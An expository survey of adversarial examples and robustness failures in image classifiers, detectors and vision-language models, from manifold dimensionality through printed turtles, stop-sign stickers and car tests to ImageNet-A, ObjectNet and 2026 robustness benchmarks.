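The set of images that a network assigns to a class with confidence above 0.9 has, strictly speaking, 3,072 dimensions for every network. A network's probabilities change continuously, so any image in the set can change very slightly in all 3,072 directions and stay in the set. Because this number is the same for every network, Salvatore and colleagues instead estimate in two ways how many directions matter.

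The participation ratio starts from the variance of the samples along each of their main directions, written λ₁, λ₂ and so on:

d = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Three equal variances give 3. Variances of 1, 1 and 0.01, which describe a cloud shaped like a thin sheet, give about 2.02.

The two-nearest-neighbour estimate compares each sample's distance to its nearest neighbour with its distance to the second nearest. On a surface with d dimensions, the median ratio of the second distance to the first is 2^(1/d), which is 1.41 for two dimensions, 1.035 for 20 and 1.0014 for 500. The estimate is too low unless the number of samples grows exponentially with d, so the group treats high estimates as lower bounds.

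| Images | Participation ratio | Two-nearest-neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs of one class | about 10 | about 20 |
| Ordinary CIFAR-10 network, one label | about 3,060 of 3,072 | at least 500 |
| Photographs matching CLIP descriptions | about 20 | about 45 |
| CLIP, one description | over 135,000 of 150,528 | at least 3,450 |

The preprint calls this difference exponential misalignment, because volume usually grows exponentially with dimension. If each direction had ten distinct settings, 20 directions would give 10²⁰ images and 3,060 directions would give 10³⁰⁶⁰.

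For CLIP, the group searched for images with a similarity of at least 0.6 to a description such as "a photo of a bedroom" or to the meaningless text "kjdbfkw hsafj asjf gjkbg". The meaningless text gave practically the same dimension as the real descriptions, and all the samples looked like noise. But 0.6 is about twice the similarity that real photographs usually reach, so the threshold excludes most pictures that fit the description.

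### From dimension to distance

If a network's "cat" region extends in nearly every direction, any picture should be close to it, and a small change should be enough to make the network label that picture "cat". To put numbers on this idea, Salvatore and colleagues replaced the region with an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere, of d dimensions, placed at random in the input space. The average squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is approximately

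(D − d)/6 + max{0, √(d/6) − R}²

where R is a typical radius of the ellipsoid (the root mean square of its radii). The first term comes from the D − d directions in which the ellipsoid has no thickness. Two random values between 0 and 1 differ by 1/6 on average after squaring, so each such direction adds 1/6. The second term is the distance that remains in the other directions if the image lies beyond the ellipsoid's edge.

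With radii spread evenly between 6 and 30, as in the group's simulation, R is about 19.3 and the formula gives these results.

| Dimensions of the ellipsoid (d) | Squared distance | Straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 509 | 22.6 |
| 250 | 470 | 21.7 |
| 1,500 | 262 | 16.2 |
| 3,060 | 13 | 3.6 |

For a full-dimensional ellipsoid, the preprint gives a squared distance of about 50, whereas the formula with these radii gives about 11. Both figures are a large fall, but they are still too big to explain adversarial examples. The usual limit of 8/255 allows a straight-line distance of at most 1.74, or about 3 when squared, and ordinary networks fail on changes well below that. The ellipsoid makes the trend plausible but does not predict the size of the changes.

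The group then compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench. Networks with higher robust accuracy had lower-dimensional manifolds, and the search had to move further from random noise to reach them. The squared distance was about 600 for the lowest-dimensional manifolds and close to zero for the highest. Distances from real photographs were slightly shorter but followed the same pattern, as did the results for a set of ImageNet networks.

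Samples from most networks looked like noise. One network with 43.21% robust accuracy still had participation ratios between 1,397 and 3,016, and its samples were unrecognisable. But a network with 71.07% robust accuracy produced recognisable horses, dogs and deer from manifolds with participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80.

### How far the dimension explains the errors

The comparison with photographs is uneven because the network's figure describes every image it confidently labels "cat", while the figure of 10 or 20 dimensions describes a collection of photographs. People would also recognise a cat in a grainy photograph, a cartoon or a small picture surrounded by static, and the grain or static can vary independently at every pixel. The set of images that people call "cat" must therefore have far more than 20 dimensions, though it presumably excludes pure static.

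The starting noise may also account for most of the 3,060. Random noise varies equally in all directions, and a million images of it would have a participation ratio of about 3,063 without any search. For an ordinary network, the search stops after a very small change, so the samples are still nearly identical to the starting noise. The method itself may also partly create the link between dimension and distance, because samples that move further keep less of their starting noise. The short distance still shows that almost any static is close to an image the network confidently labels "cat".

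*Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) shows that the participation ratio is badly biased when samples are few. The bias matters little for CIFAR-10, where the estimates levelled off as the number of samples approached a million. The estimates for CLIP and the ordinary ImageNet network were still rising, so they are lower bounds.

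Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, also searched for images that CLIP matches to a description, but they built each image as a sum of layers, from a single block of colour up to 224 by 224 pixels, and adjusted all the layers together. They also shifted the image at random and added noise during the search. For "a photo of a volcanic eruption in Iceland", this method produced a recognisable volcano, whereas adjusting the pixels directly produced noise-like patterns. CLIP therefore matches both recognisable pictures and noise-like patterns to descriptions, and samples from one search can't show how common each kind is.

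Independent work also supports a high dimension. In *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022) cut random flat slices through the input space, each passing through a training image of another class, and searched only within the slice for inputs that the network gave a chosen label. In a three-dimensional room, a random line nearly always meets a given endless flat sheet but nearly always misses a given line, so the size of the smallest slice that reliably meets a region indicates the region's dimension. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, every label's region had more than 3,000 dimensions, although the searches did not begin from noise.

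However, Fort and colleagues also found that networks with higher-dimensional regions were more accurate on images with random noise and other common kinds of damage. More training images raised the dimension, and training on random labels lowered it. The 2026 preprint, by contrast, links high dimension to poor robustness against deliberate changes. Both results may be right, because tolerating accidental damage and resisting an attack are different abilities, but a low dimension is not a sign of a better network in general.

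The comparison of 18 networks also shows only a correlation. Adversarial training, which most robust networks share, could both improve robustness and shrink the manifold without one causing the other. The 0.9 threshold complicates the comparison further, because robust networks are usually less confident than that even when they are right. The threshold therefore excludes many ordinary cat images from their "cat" manifolds but few from an ordinary network's. A better test would be to train networks specifically to have low-dimensional manifolds and see whether their robust accuracy rises.

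Even the most robust networks in the comparison had an average participation ratio of about 250, roughly 25 times the figure for photographs. Salvatore and colleagues think this remaining gap is why adversarial examples persist. Their formula barely supports this, because an ellipsoid with 250 dimensions is almost as far from a random image as one with 20. The leading robust network still mislabels about a quarter of CIFAR-10 test images under attack, so something other than the number of dimensions, perhaps the shape or position of the regions, must cause many of its errors.

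## The printed turtle labelled a rifle, and altered road signs

GoogLeNet received the altered panda as an exact list of pixel values. An attacker who alters a real object cannot control those values exactly, because what a camera records changes with distance, angle and light. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio had already photographed prints of altered images with a phone, and networks still mislabelled the pictures. But they held the phone close to the prints and almost straight on, while a car's camera records a road sign from varying distances and angles.

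### The objection from moving cameras

Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, argued that movement would make such alterations ineffective. A car takes many pictures as it approaches a stop sign. An alteration that works from only a few positions would cause errors in only a few pictures, so a majority vote over all of them would still identify the sign.

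The researchers tested altered stop signs on YOLO, an object detector. Unlike a classifier, it searches a scene for objects and labels each one. They altered 100 pictures of stop signs in three ways, printed them and photographed the prints. With one of the methods, YOLO found 29% of the altered signs and 65% of the unaltered ones from half a metre away. From 1.5 metres, it found 27% of the altered signs and 28% of the unaltered ones, so the alteration had almost no effect at that distance. The researchers also fixed printed signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. YOLO rarely made mistakes, though it labelled one altered sign "sports ball" in two frames.

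This evidence was weaker than the paper's title suggested. From 1.5 metres YOLO missed most of the unaltered signs too, so an alteration could do little further harm. The group had also calculated each alteration for a single fixed picture. They recognised this limit and asked whether anyone could build an alteration that works under most viewing conditions. If not, they thought adversarial examples might be a curiosity with little practical effect.

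### The turtle and the baseball

Three groups that succeeded with real objects all searched for an alteration that works on average over many viewing conditions. Suppose an object has five possible views. An alteration tuned to one of them might give the wrong label a probability of 99% in that view and 1% in the other four, an average of about 21%. An alteration that gives 80% in every view has a much higher average, so the search selects it instead. The wider the range of distances, angles and lighting an alteration has to work in, the more it generally has to change the object's appearance.

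Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues applied this idea to the surface colours of a 3D-printed turtle in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017). They attacked InceptionV3, which labels 78% of ImageNet test images correctly, and they knew its weights. They picked the wrong labels at random, "rifle" for the turtle and "espresso" for a baseball, so neither label reflects a resemblance to the object. InceptionV3 labelled unaltered prints of both objects correctly every time. The table also includes their larger, simulated tests.

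| What the group altered | Views | Chosen wrong label | Other wrong label | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 flat pictures (simulated) | 1,000 each | 96.4% | 2.7% | 0.9% |
| 10 objects, 20 wrong labels each (simulated) | 100 each | 83.4% | 15.5% | 1.1% |
| Printed turtle | 100 photographs | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Printed baseball | 100 photographs | 59% | 31% | 10% |

One printed object is enough to show that a fixed pattern can mislead a classifier from nearly every angle. Only two objects were printed, a small sample, but the simulations make it unlikely that the turtle fooled the classifier by luck. The simulations are weaker evidence of how well such an object would fool a network whose weights the attacker doesn't know.

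### A sticker for any scene

In *Adversarial Patch* (2017), Brown, Mané and colleagues designed a sticker that makes a network label any picture containing it "toaster", wherever the sticker lies. They did not try to hide the sticker. In their demonstration, the ImageNet network VGG16 labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. After they put the sticker on the table, VGG16 labelled the scene "toaster" with 99% confidence.

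In their main tests, Brown and colleagues digitally pasted patches at random places in photographs. They tested five ImageNet networks, using 400 images for each patch size. The patches fooled the networks far more often than a picture of a real toaster did. A patch designed on four of the networks could also fool the fifth, but it had to be fairly large. The evidence for the printed sticker is weaker, since they gave no success rate for it. The sticker fooled a phone app only when it filled much of the picture.

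"Adversarial Patch" suggested that its printed patch, which made a classifier label a banana as a toaster, works because the classifier must return a single label. Such a classifier learns to pick the most prominent object, and the patch affects the network more strongly than any real object would. If so, a detector that can label several objects in an image should report both a toaster and a banana.

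Adversarial training against pixel changes of up to 8/255 does not guarantee protection against a patch, which can change a pixel's value from 0 to 1. Brown and colleagues pointed out that an attacker often does not need an invisible change, because many systems run without anyone checking their input.

### Stickers on a stop sign

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, stuck black and white rectangles on a real stop sign. To a person, it looks like a vandalised stop sign. They built two small classifiers to attack. One classified 17 kinds of American sign with 91% test accuracy. The other classified German signs, with American stop signs in place of the German ones, and its test accuracy was 95.7%.

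The group photographed the sign from 15 combinations of distance and angle, between 5 and 40 feet away. They then filmed it with a phone from a car moving at up to 20 mph and tested every tenth frame. The table shows how often each classifier gave the speed limit the researchers had chosen.

| Classifier | Chosen wrong label | 15 fixed positions | Frames from the moving car |
|---|---|---|---|
| American signs | Speed limit 45 | 100% | 84.8% |
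| German signs | Speed limit 80 | 80% | 87.5% |

The American classifier's confidence in "speed limit 45" ranged from 37% to 79% across the 15 positions. Where it was lowest, the classifier gave "stop" 31%. A different set of stickers, which imitated graffiti, produced the chosen label from only 10 of the 15 positions.

The frames from the moving car contradict the prediction that a changing distance would defeat alterations, but only for classifiers. Software in a car has to find the sign before it can read it, whereas in this test every frame was cropped to the sign by hand before the classifier received it. With less careful cropping, the American classifier gave the chosen label in about 70% of cases and some wrong label in 90%. For the German classifier, the figures were about 60% and 100%.

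### From classifiers to detectors

*Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (October 2017) used data shared by Eykholt and colleagues and reported that the stickers that misled the classifiers did not mislead standard detectors.

In December, three of the four sceptics published *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (2017), in which they built physical objects that fooled both YOLO and Faster R-CNN, another standard detector. They had expected this to be hard because a detector draws its own box around each object and places it imprecisely, which shifts and rescales any pattern inside. They needed large, visible changes to overcome this. *ShapeShifter* (2018), which also targeted Faster R-CNN, altered stop signs so obviously that people would probably notice, though they would still recognise the signs. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object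 Detectors* (2018) added stickers that made a detector report a stop sign where there was none.

An attacker who can change a sign this visibly has simpler options. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) points out that anyone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down. Wind also knocks signs down, so a self-driving car has to cope with missing signs anyway. Ismail (2026), in *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked*, similarly argues that if a sign were covered, the car would still detect crossing traffic and brake. These are good reasons to doubt that altered stop signs create a new danger. They apply less well to stickers that make a car detect a stop sign where there is none, because people ignore such stickers but would notice a fake sign.

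### Cars on sale

Early tests suggested that the systems in real cars had the same problem. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that altered signs consistently fooled a commercial car's recognition system in real driving. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022) describes false road markings that led Tesla's Autopilot to follow a fake lane towards oncoming traffic. These tests were of individual systems, so it is unclear how typical the results were.

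In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at a security conference in 2025, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four car models from 2023 and 2024. The cars came from brands with about a third of the American market for traffic sign recognition systems. The researchers used three published methods for making a sign undetectable, including the one from Eykholt's team, and designed each alteration on one of two publicly available detectors. They tested stop signs and 25 mph signs in 30 combinations of method, detector, sign and car, and ran each combination three times.

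The car recognised the altered sign every time in 28 of the 30 combinations and missed it every time in the other two. The attacks' success rate was 6.7%, whereas the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for attacks transferred to other academic models. Both successes involved stop signs and the same car model, which still recognised every altered speed limit sign. One of them used the method of Eykholt's team, which had originally transferred at a rate of only 18.9%. A car on sale can therefore be more vulnerable than a laboratory model, but an alteration that fools one car gives little reason to expect that it will fool another.

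Wang and colleagues traced part of the gap to the cars' memory. They showed a sign to a parked car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four models had kept the sign in memory until they passed it. To hide a sign from such a car, an alteration must work at every moment of the approach. To create a false sign, it needs to work only once. If the chance of success is p at each of m moments, and the moments are independent, the chances for the whole approach are

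hidden sign: p^m

false sign: 1 − (1 − p)^m

Suppose an alteration has a 50% chance of fooling the network at each of five independent moments during an approach. It would hide a real sign at all five moments in 3% of approaches, and create a false sign at least once in 97%. An average over frames would give 50% for both.

The difference is large for real alterations too. When the group tested the Eykholt team's method on a detector whose weights they knew, the alterations hid the sign in every frame from 25 to 30 metres away but in only 10% of frames from 5 to 10 metres. The average success rate over all distances was 56.8%, but the estimated success rate over a whole approach was 6.6%. The objection about moving cameras was therefore partly right. Changes in distance weaken many alterations, and a car that stores each detection needs to detect the sign only once, which is less than a majority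 vote requires.

Memory can't be the whole explanation, because the fourth car model did not keep signs in memory, yet all six combinations tested on it failed. Manufacturers don't publish their software, so the remaining causes are unknown.

The low speed of the tests also made the signs easier for the cars to detect. For safety, the group drove at 5 mph on the roof of a car park, in bright afternoon sun. At that speed a car takes about 13 seconds to cover the last 30 metres, compared with about 2 seconds at 30 mph. As an invented example, if a car needs one second to detect a sign and an alteration has an 80% chance of hiding it in each second, the sign would stay hidden in about 5% of slow approaches and 64% of fast ones. This calculation treats each second as independent, which is not true in practice. The group also didn't test false signs on the cars, or alterations that turn one sign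 into another. By the group's own formula, false signs should be much easier to achieve, so the low success rate is not evidence that the cars are safe from them.

### Tests from 2026

Recent work has moved from altering single signs to attacking networks that plan a car's route directly from camera images. *Off the Rails* (2026) tested printed-style patches on recorded driving scenes. On one recording, the collision rate of two planning systems, DiffusionDrive and GTRS-Dense, rose from 16.7% to 33.3%. Rates of one sixth and one third suggest a small number of scenes. A planner that crashes in a sixth of them without any attack is also not ready for the road. The patches never made the planners leave the road or drive the wrong way.

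*Beyond Crash* (2026) used physical vehicles indoors. A phone on the back of the front car displayed patches meant to lead the following car along a route the attacker had chosen. The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car* reports that signs with written commands can also mislead some driving models. According to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026), black and white stripes could make a vehicle or robot misjudge its distance from an obstacle.

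Frequent errors in one component may not affect how the car drives. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier work in which attacks made a detector miss its target more than 70% of the time, but the complete driving system behaved the same because tracking and planning software made up for the errors. Results from recorded scenes are therefore a poor guide to accidents.

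Systems that only recognise objects have fewer other ways to catch a mistake. In August 2026, Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota And Flock's Cameras Couldn't Tell* reported that a hacker had covered a Toyota with a wrap and that cameras made by Flock, which sells number-plate readers, failed to recognise it as a car. This is a trade-press report about one vehicle, not a controlled trial, but the cameras are already in use.

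## The dragonfly labelled a banana, and other errors on unaltered photographs

Networks also mislabel photographs that nobody has altered. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) collected 7,500 of them in *Natural Adversarial Examples* and named the set ImageNet-A. They selected these photographs because classifiers get them wrong, and the selection has a large effect on the scores. According to Gizmodo, a network labelled a picture of a dragonfly "banana", and the researchers guessed that a yellow shovel near the insect caused the error. A network also labelled a candle "jack-o'-lantern" with 99.94% confidence, although there was no carved pumpkin in the picture.

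### Selecting the photographs

Hendrycks and colleagues chose 200 of the 1,000 ImageNet labels so that any mix-up would be a glaring error, like confusing a Persian cat with a candle, rather than a forgivable one, like confusing a Norwich terrier with a Norfolk terrier. They downloaded pictures that users of iNaturalist, Flickr and other sites had already tagged, and ran them through two versions of ResNet-50, a widely used network. Each version labelled ten crops of every picture. The researchers threw a picture out if any crop received the correct label, or if either network gave the correct label more than 15% confidence.

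Some mistakes, such as confusing Persian cats with lynxes, were far more common than others, so the group kept at most 15 pictures of each mistake. They then chose clear pictures by hand, checking that each showed only one of the classes. The table shows this process for the dragonflies.

| Stage | Photographs left |
|---|---|
| Download from iNaturalist | 81,413 |
| After the ResNet-50 filter | 8,925 |
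| After limiting repeats of the same mistake | 1,452 |
| After selection by hand | 80 |

The group estimated that its graduate students, who had memorised the classes, could label about 90% of ImageNet-A correctly. Ordinary networks label at least 90% of standard ImageNet pictures from these classes correctly, but they scored far lower on ImageNet-A.

| Network | Accuracy on ImageNet-A |
|---|---|
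| AlexNet, the 2012 network of Krizhevsky and colleagues | 1.77% |
| ResNet-50, newly trained | 2.17% |
| ResNet-152, a deeper version | 6.05% |
| ResNet-50, first trained on about ten times as many images | 11.41% |
| Res2Net-152, a modified design | 22.4% |
| DeiT-base, a transformer | 28.2% |

(A transformer compares patches of the image with one another instead of sliding filters over it.)

Adversarial training, the most successful defence against tiny pixel changes, didn't help. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 scored 1.68% on ImageNet-A, slightly less than the ordinary one. Accuracy also stayed below 2% when a network was trained on four fifths of ImageNet-A and tested on the remaining fifth. This suggests that the pictures don't share one simple flaw, since a network should have been able to learn it from 6,000 examples.

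Hendrycks and colleagues looked through tens of thousands of candidate pictures and found several kinds of mistake. Some networks applied a label too broadly, such as "harvestman", a long-legged relative of spiders, for thin radiating lines. Others relied on colour, texture or background, for example by associating snow with shovels. The label could also change erratically between similar pictures. Different shots of one swimming alligator were labelled "cliff", "lynx" and "fox squirrel".

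### What the selection does to the scores

A score of 2% applies only to the 8,925 dragonfly photographs that remained after filtering. The filter had removed the other 89% because a ResNet-50 labelled at least one crop of each correctly or came close. A network that labelled all of the removed photographs correctly, but only 2% of the rest, would still be about 89% accurate on the whole download.

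The score is better understood as a measure of how much networks share their mistakes. Suppose networks A and B each label 90% of 10,000 photographs correctly, and we collect the 1,000 that A gets wrong. A scores zero on this collection, however accurate it is overall. If B's mistakes are unrelated to A's, B still scores 90%. If B makes the same mistakes as A, it scores zero too.

The networks of 2019 were close to the second case, even those with very different designs from ResNet-50. General difficulty can explain only a small part of this overlap, because although dim or cluttered pictures are harder for any viewer, people could label about 90% of these pictures. Networks trained on ImageNet evidently share many of their errors on ordinary photographs, as they do on altered ones.

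The selection also makes comparisons between networks unfair. A network that closely resembles ResNet-50 will repeat its mistakes and score badly. An equally good network of another kind may fail on pictures that ResNet-50 labels correctly, which the filter discarded. Some of the difference between ResNet-50's 2% and the transformer's 28% may therefore arise because the transformer makes different mistakes rather than fewer. To find out how much, one would also have to collect pictures that the transformer gets wrong and test ResNet-50 on them.

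Hendrycks and colleagues built a second collection, ImageNet-O, from 2,000 photographs of things that are not on a network's list of labels. ImageNet's 1,000 labels include "triceratops", but not *Tyrannosaurus rex*, which appears in ImageNet-O. The group kept only pictures that ResNet-50 had labelled with high confidence. An ideal classifier would be less confident about these pictures than about pictures of things on its list, but the networks' confidence separated the two kinds little better than chance. The selection guaranteed a poor result for ResNet-50 here too, and the new finding was that other networks did almost as badly.

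### Household objects on the wrong background

One way to avoid this bias is to decide how to take the photographs before any network has seen them. For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) paid crowd workers to photograph everyday objects at home with a phone app, and varied the background, the object's rotation and the camera's viewpoint at random. A chair in ObjectNet may lie on its side on a bed, whereas chairs in ImageNet usually stand upright in a room.

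The collection has 50,000 pictures in 313 categories and deliberately has no training set, so that networks can't learn its style. *ObjectNet* describes it as easier than ImageNet because the objects are mostly centred and in full view, but harder because of the three controls. *Object-recognition dataset stumps the world’s best vision models*, an article from MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, reports that leading networks scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet.

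Barbu and colleagues attributed the fall in accuracy to the controls, but other things also changed. MIT CSAIL mentions that many workers lived outside the United States, so some objects, such as ripe oranges that are green, may look unfamiliar. *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) raises a more serious objection. The researchers gave classifiers whole scenes, often with several objects, although a classifier returns a single label and can't determine which object the photographer meant. *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) develops this criticism by reanalysing the same pictures.

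According to *Complementary datasets to COCO* (2022), performance rose by 20% to 30% when the networks received only the part of the picture containing the object. If these are percentage points, clutter explains roughly half or more of the original fall. A large fall remains even with the cropped pictures. Someone also had to draw a box around each object first, which doesn't happen when a classifier is in ordinary use.

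### School buses in random poses

In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) rendered detailed 3D models of 30 objects that a driver might meet, such as a school bus, a fire truck and a traffic light, on a plain background to remove clutter. They gave the pictures to Inception-v3, the network that labelled the printed turtle "rifle".

The researchers first rendered 36 common views of each object to check that the artificial pictures were realistic enough. Inception-v3 labelled 83.23% of these correctly, which is better than its score on real ImageNet photographs. They then chose each object's rotation, position and distance at random, keeping its centre within the frame. For the median object, the network labelled only 3.09% of these poses correctly.

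Tilting an object by as little as 8° could turn a correct label into a wrong one, but changing the lighting made little difference. Ball-shaped objects, which look much the same from every side, caused far fewer errors. The network also mislabelled some real photographs of vehicles in unusual positions, including overturned ones.

The 97% figure is still easy to misread. The random poses include objects so distant that they fill little of the picture, and correct labels were much more common when the object was close. People would probably struggle with some of these pictures too. Buses on real roads also don't appear in every orientation equally often, as they do in the random poses.

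Alcorn and colleagues also stress that the errors carry over to other networks. Of the poses that fooled Inception-v3, 99.9% also fooled AlexNet and 99.4% fooled ResNet-50. This is weaker evidence of shared mistakes than it looks, because if ResNet-50 fails on 97% of all poses, it will fail on about 97% of any random selection of them. The poses also fooled the object detector YOLOv3, which was trained on a different collection of photographs, 75.5% of the time, but that rate can't be judged without knowing how often YOLOv3 fails on random poses.

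The typical confidence was 41% for correct labels and 21% for wrong ones, so a system that ignored uncertain labels would avoid many of the errors. Some would remain, because the 30 objects received 797 different wrong labels with a confidence of more than 70%. Adding misclassified poses to the training images did not help much with new objects of the same kinds, such as a different school bus.

### One average for many kinds of picture

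These cases are examples of distribution shift, which means that the images a network meets in use differ from its training images, either in kind or in how often each kind occurs. Each kind of picture counts towards test accuracy in proportion to its share of the test:

accuracy = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + …

where w₁ is the share of the first kind of picture and a₁ is the network's accuracy on it. The table applies this to the school buses and other objects, treating 83.23% as the accuracy on common views and 3.09% as the accuracy on random poses.

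| Share of random poses | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0% | 83.2% |
| 1% | 82.4% |
| 10% | 75.2% |
| 50% | 43.2% |
| 100% | 3.1% |

If one test picture in a hundred shows a random pose, the almost total failure on such pictures lowers the score by less than a percentage point. A larger test with the same mixture would measure the 82.4% more precisely but would leave the failure just as hard to see. A fleet of cars that drives for long enough will meet an overturned bus, and the accuracy that matters then is its accuracy on overturned buses. Alcorn and colleagues cite a fatal crash in which Tesla's Autopilot failed to recognise a white truck against a bright sky, and suggest that the view may have been unlike anything in its training data.

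Hendrycks and colleagues estimated the size of the shift from standard test images to ImageNet-A with the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the features that a network extracts from two collections of images and doesn't depend on their labels. The distance between two standard ImageNet test collections is about 1, and the distance from either of them to ImageNet-A is about 50. This confirms that the pictures differ as a group, but it doesn't show which differences cause the errors.

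### Absent sheep and an elephant in the living room

An object can also have an ordinary shape and pose but unusual surroundings. Shane (2018), in *This Neural Net Hallucinates Sheep*, gave landscape photographs to Microsoft Azure's image recognition service, which writes captions and tags. The service reported sheep in every green, treeless landscape she tried, even though these contained none. She suggested that nearly all the training pictures of sheep showed such places, so the network had learned to associate the word "sheep" with the grass as much as with the animal.

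Networks labelled real sheep "cat" when the sheep were indoors, "dog" when they were on leads or in someone's arms, and "flowers" when they had been painted orange. Goats in trees were labelled as birds or giraffes. Most of these examples came from a second captioning program, NeuralTalk2, and Shane was collecting amusing mistakes, so they don't show how often such errors happened. But they are easy to explain as distribution shift. If almost every sheep in the test pictures stands in a field, a network that responds partly to fields will score well, and the score will not measure how it handles sheep outside fields or fields without sheep.

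In *The Elephant in the Room*, Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018) separated objects from their usual surroundings more systematically. They cut an elephant out of one photograph and pasted it into various positions in a picture of a living room. This altered the picture, but they did not adjust the pixels to fool a network. A leading object detector missed the elephant in many positions and labelled it "chair" in one. In some versions the detector also no longer found a cup or a book, and in one it changed a chair's label to "couch".

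To see how common this was, the group repeated the procedure with 29 pictures, moving the pasted object five pixels at a time. For each position, they compared the detector's boxes and labels for the original objects before and after pasting, and scored the match from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). The table shows how many positions scored below a lenient threshold of 0.5 and a strict one of 0.99.

| Position of the pasted object | Below 0.5 | Below 0.99 |
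|---|---|---|
| Anywhere | 20.6% | 75.6% |
| Covering at most a fifth of any other object | 6.7% | 51.3% |
| Covering no other object | 4.5% | 22.4% |

The strict threshold counts even a slight shift of a box, so the lenient column is a better measure of real errors. Most of those happened when the pasted object hid part of another object, which makes recognition harder for anyone. The 4.5% is surprising because in those cases the detector lost or relabelled objects that were still in full view.

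Rosenfeld and colleagues think that features from different objects get mixed together. They tested this on a photograph of a partly hidden cat that YOLOv3 had labelled "zebra". When they blacked out everything outside the cat's bounding box, the label stayed the same. When they also blacked out the background inside the box, the label became "cat". Filling the area outside the box with random noise then changed the label to "dog". So the label depended on pixels that weren't part of the cat, including some outside the box.

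A detector's last step may add to the problem. When several candidate boxes overlap, the detector keeps the one with the highest score and drops the rest. If a pasted object hides the highest-scoring box, the detector may keep a box it would have dropped, and this can affect other boxes. Pasting also leaves sharp, unnatural edges, which may cause some errors that a real elephant would not. The group found similar errors after copying an object to another place in the same picture, so strange combinations of objects can't be the only cause. In one such picture, the detector labelled a cow's foot "remote" when it was near a television.

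### Vision-language models and the hard photographs

Newer models do better on ImageNet-A, though they still make many errors. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, 2026) audited 22 vision-language models from several families, including CLIP and the more recent SigLIP2, which also matches images with text. It tested them on ImageNet-A, on photographs of objects with misleading words attached, and on artificial pictures of ten kinds of animal. To make the artificial pictures, a search program repeatedly changed the description given to an image generator and kept descriptions whose pictures a classifier got wrong. One was "two green dogs wearing clothes stretching on a foggy day".

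CLIP's accuracy on the artificial animals was 38.25%. This is another collection of selected failures, so the figure doesn't show how accurate CLIP is on ordinary pictures of animals. SigLIP2 did best in nearly all the classification tests, and Jia and colleagues think this may be because its training pictures were more varied.

The group also tested versions of CLIP with additional adversarial training. These scored 34.17% on ImageNet-A, worse than ordinary CLIP but better than the 28.2% of the best network in the 2019 paper's table, and far better than ResNet-50's 2%. It is less clear how much of this progress reflects real understanding of hard pictures, because ImageNet-A's photographs came from public websites and may be among the web images the newer models were trained on. The newer models also differ more from ResNet-50, so they may be less likely to fail on photographs chosen because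 ResNet-50 misclassified them.

The result for adversarial training agrees with the one from 2019. Training a network to resist tiny, deliberate changes does not help it classify difficult photographs, and may make it less accurate on them. Jia and colleagues also switched off small parts of CLIP one at a time to look for the source of its errors. They found no consistent pattern for ImageNet-A, which suggests that these errors have no single cause that an engineer could remove.

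### Upside-down pictures in 2026

Unusual views remain a problem for models that answer questions about images. In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) altered pictures from two collections of multiple-choice questions in 49 ways, including blur, fog, rotation and compression, but left the questions unchanged. They applied 42 of the alterations at three strengths and the other seven, such as turning the picture upside down, in one form only, for a total of 133 settings.

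They tested 11 models with publicly available weights, each with 4 billion to 30 billion adjustable numbers, and based the main results on nine of them. On 869 questions from MMBench, a general test of perception and reasoning, these nine answered between 85.3% and 90.7% correctly when the pictures were unaltered. The table gives the average drop in accuracy for some of the alterations.

| Alteration | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) |
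|---|---|
| Strong darkening | 1.6 |
| Removing all colour | 3.2 |
| Swapping left and right | 6.9 |
| Mild glass blur, which scrambles fine detail | 8.1 |
| Inverting the colours | 10.1 |
| Turning the picture upside down | 10.3 |

Most mild alterations lowered a model's accuracy by one point or less, so these models remain accurate despite much of what a poor camera does to a picture. But the worst setting for each model lowered its accuracy by 26 to 34 points. The most harmful alterations were strong distortions of shape and a form of resizing. How bad a picture looks to a person did not reliably predict the loss, since mild glass blur reduced accuracy about five times as much as strong darkening.

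Some of these falls in score overstate the models' mistakes. Mirroring a picture can change the correct answer to a question about what is on the left, and inverting the colours changes the answer to a question about colour. Saxena and colleagues kept the original answers, so a model that described the altered picture accurately could lose points. This can't explain the effect of glass blur, which doesn't swap left and right.

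Accuracy fell less on the second collection, MMMU-Pro, which has harder questions on academic subjects. Turning the picture upside down lowered accuracy by 4.2 points. But the answers also depended less on the pictures. Removing the image entirely lowered accuracy by only 11.9 points, compared with 46.7 on MMBench, so a model can look robust to changes in the image because it gets much of its answer from the text.

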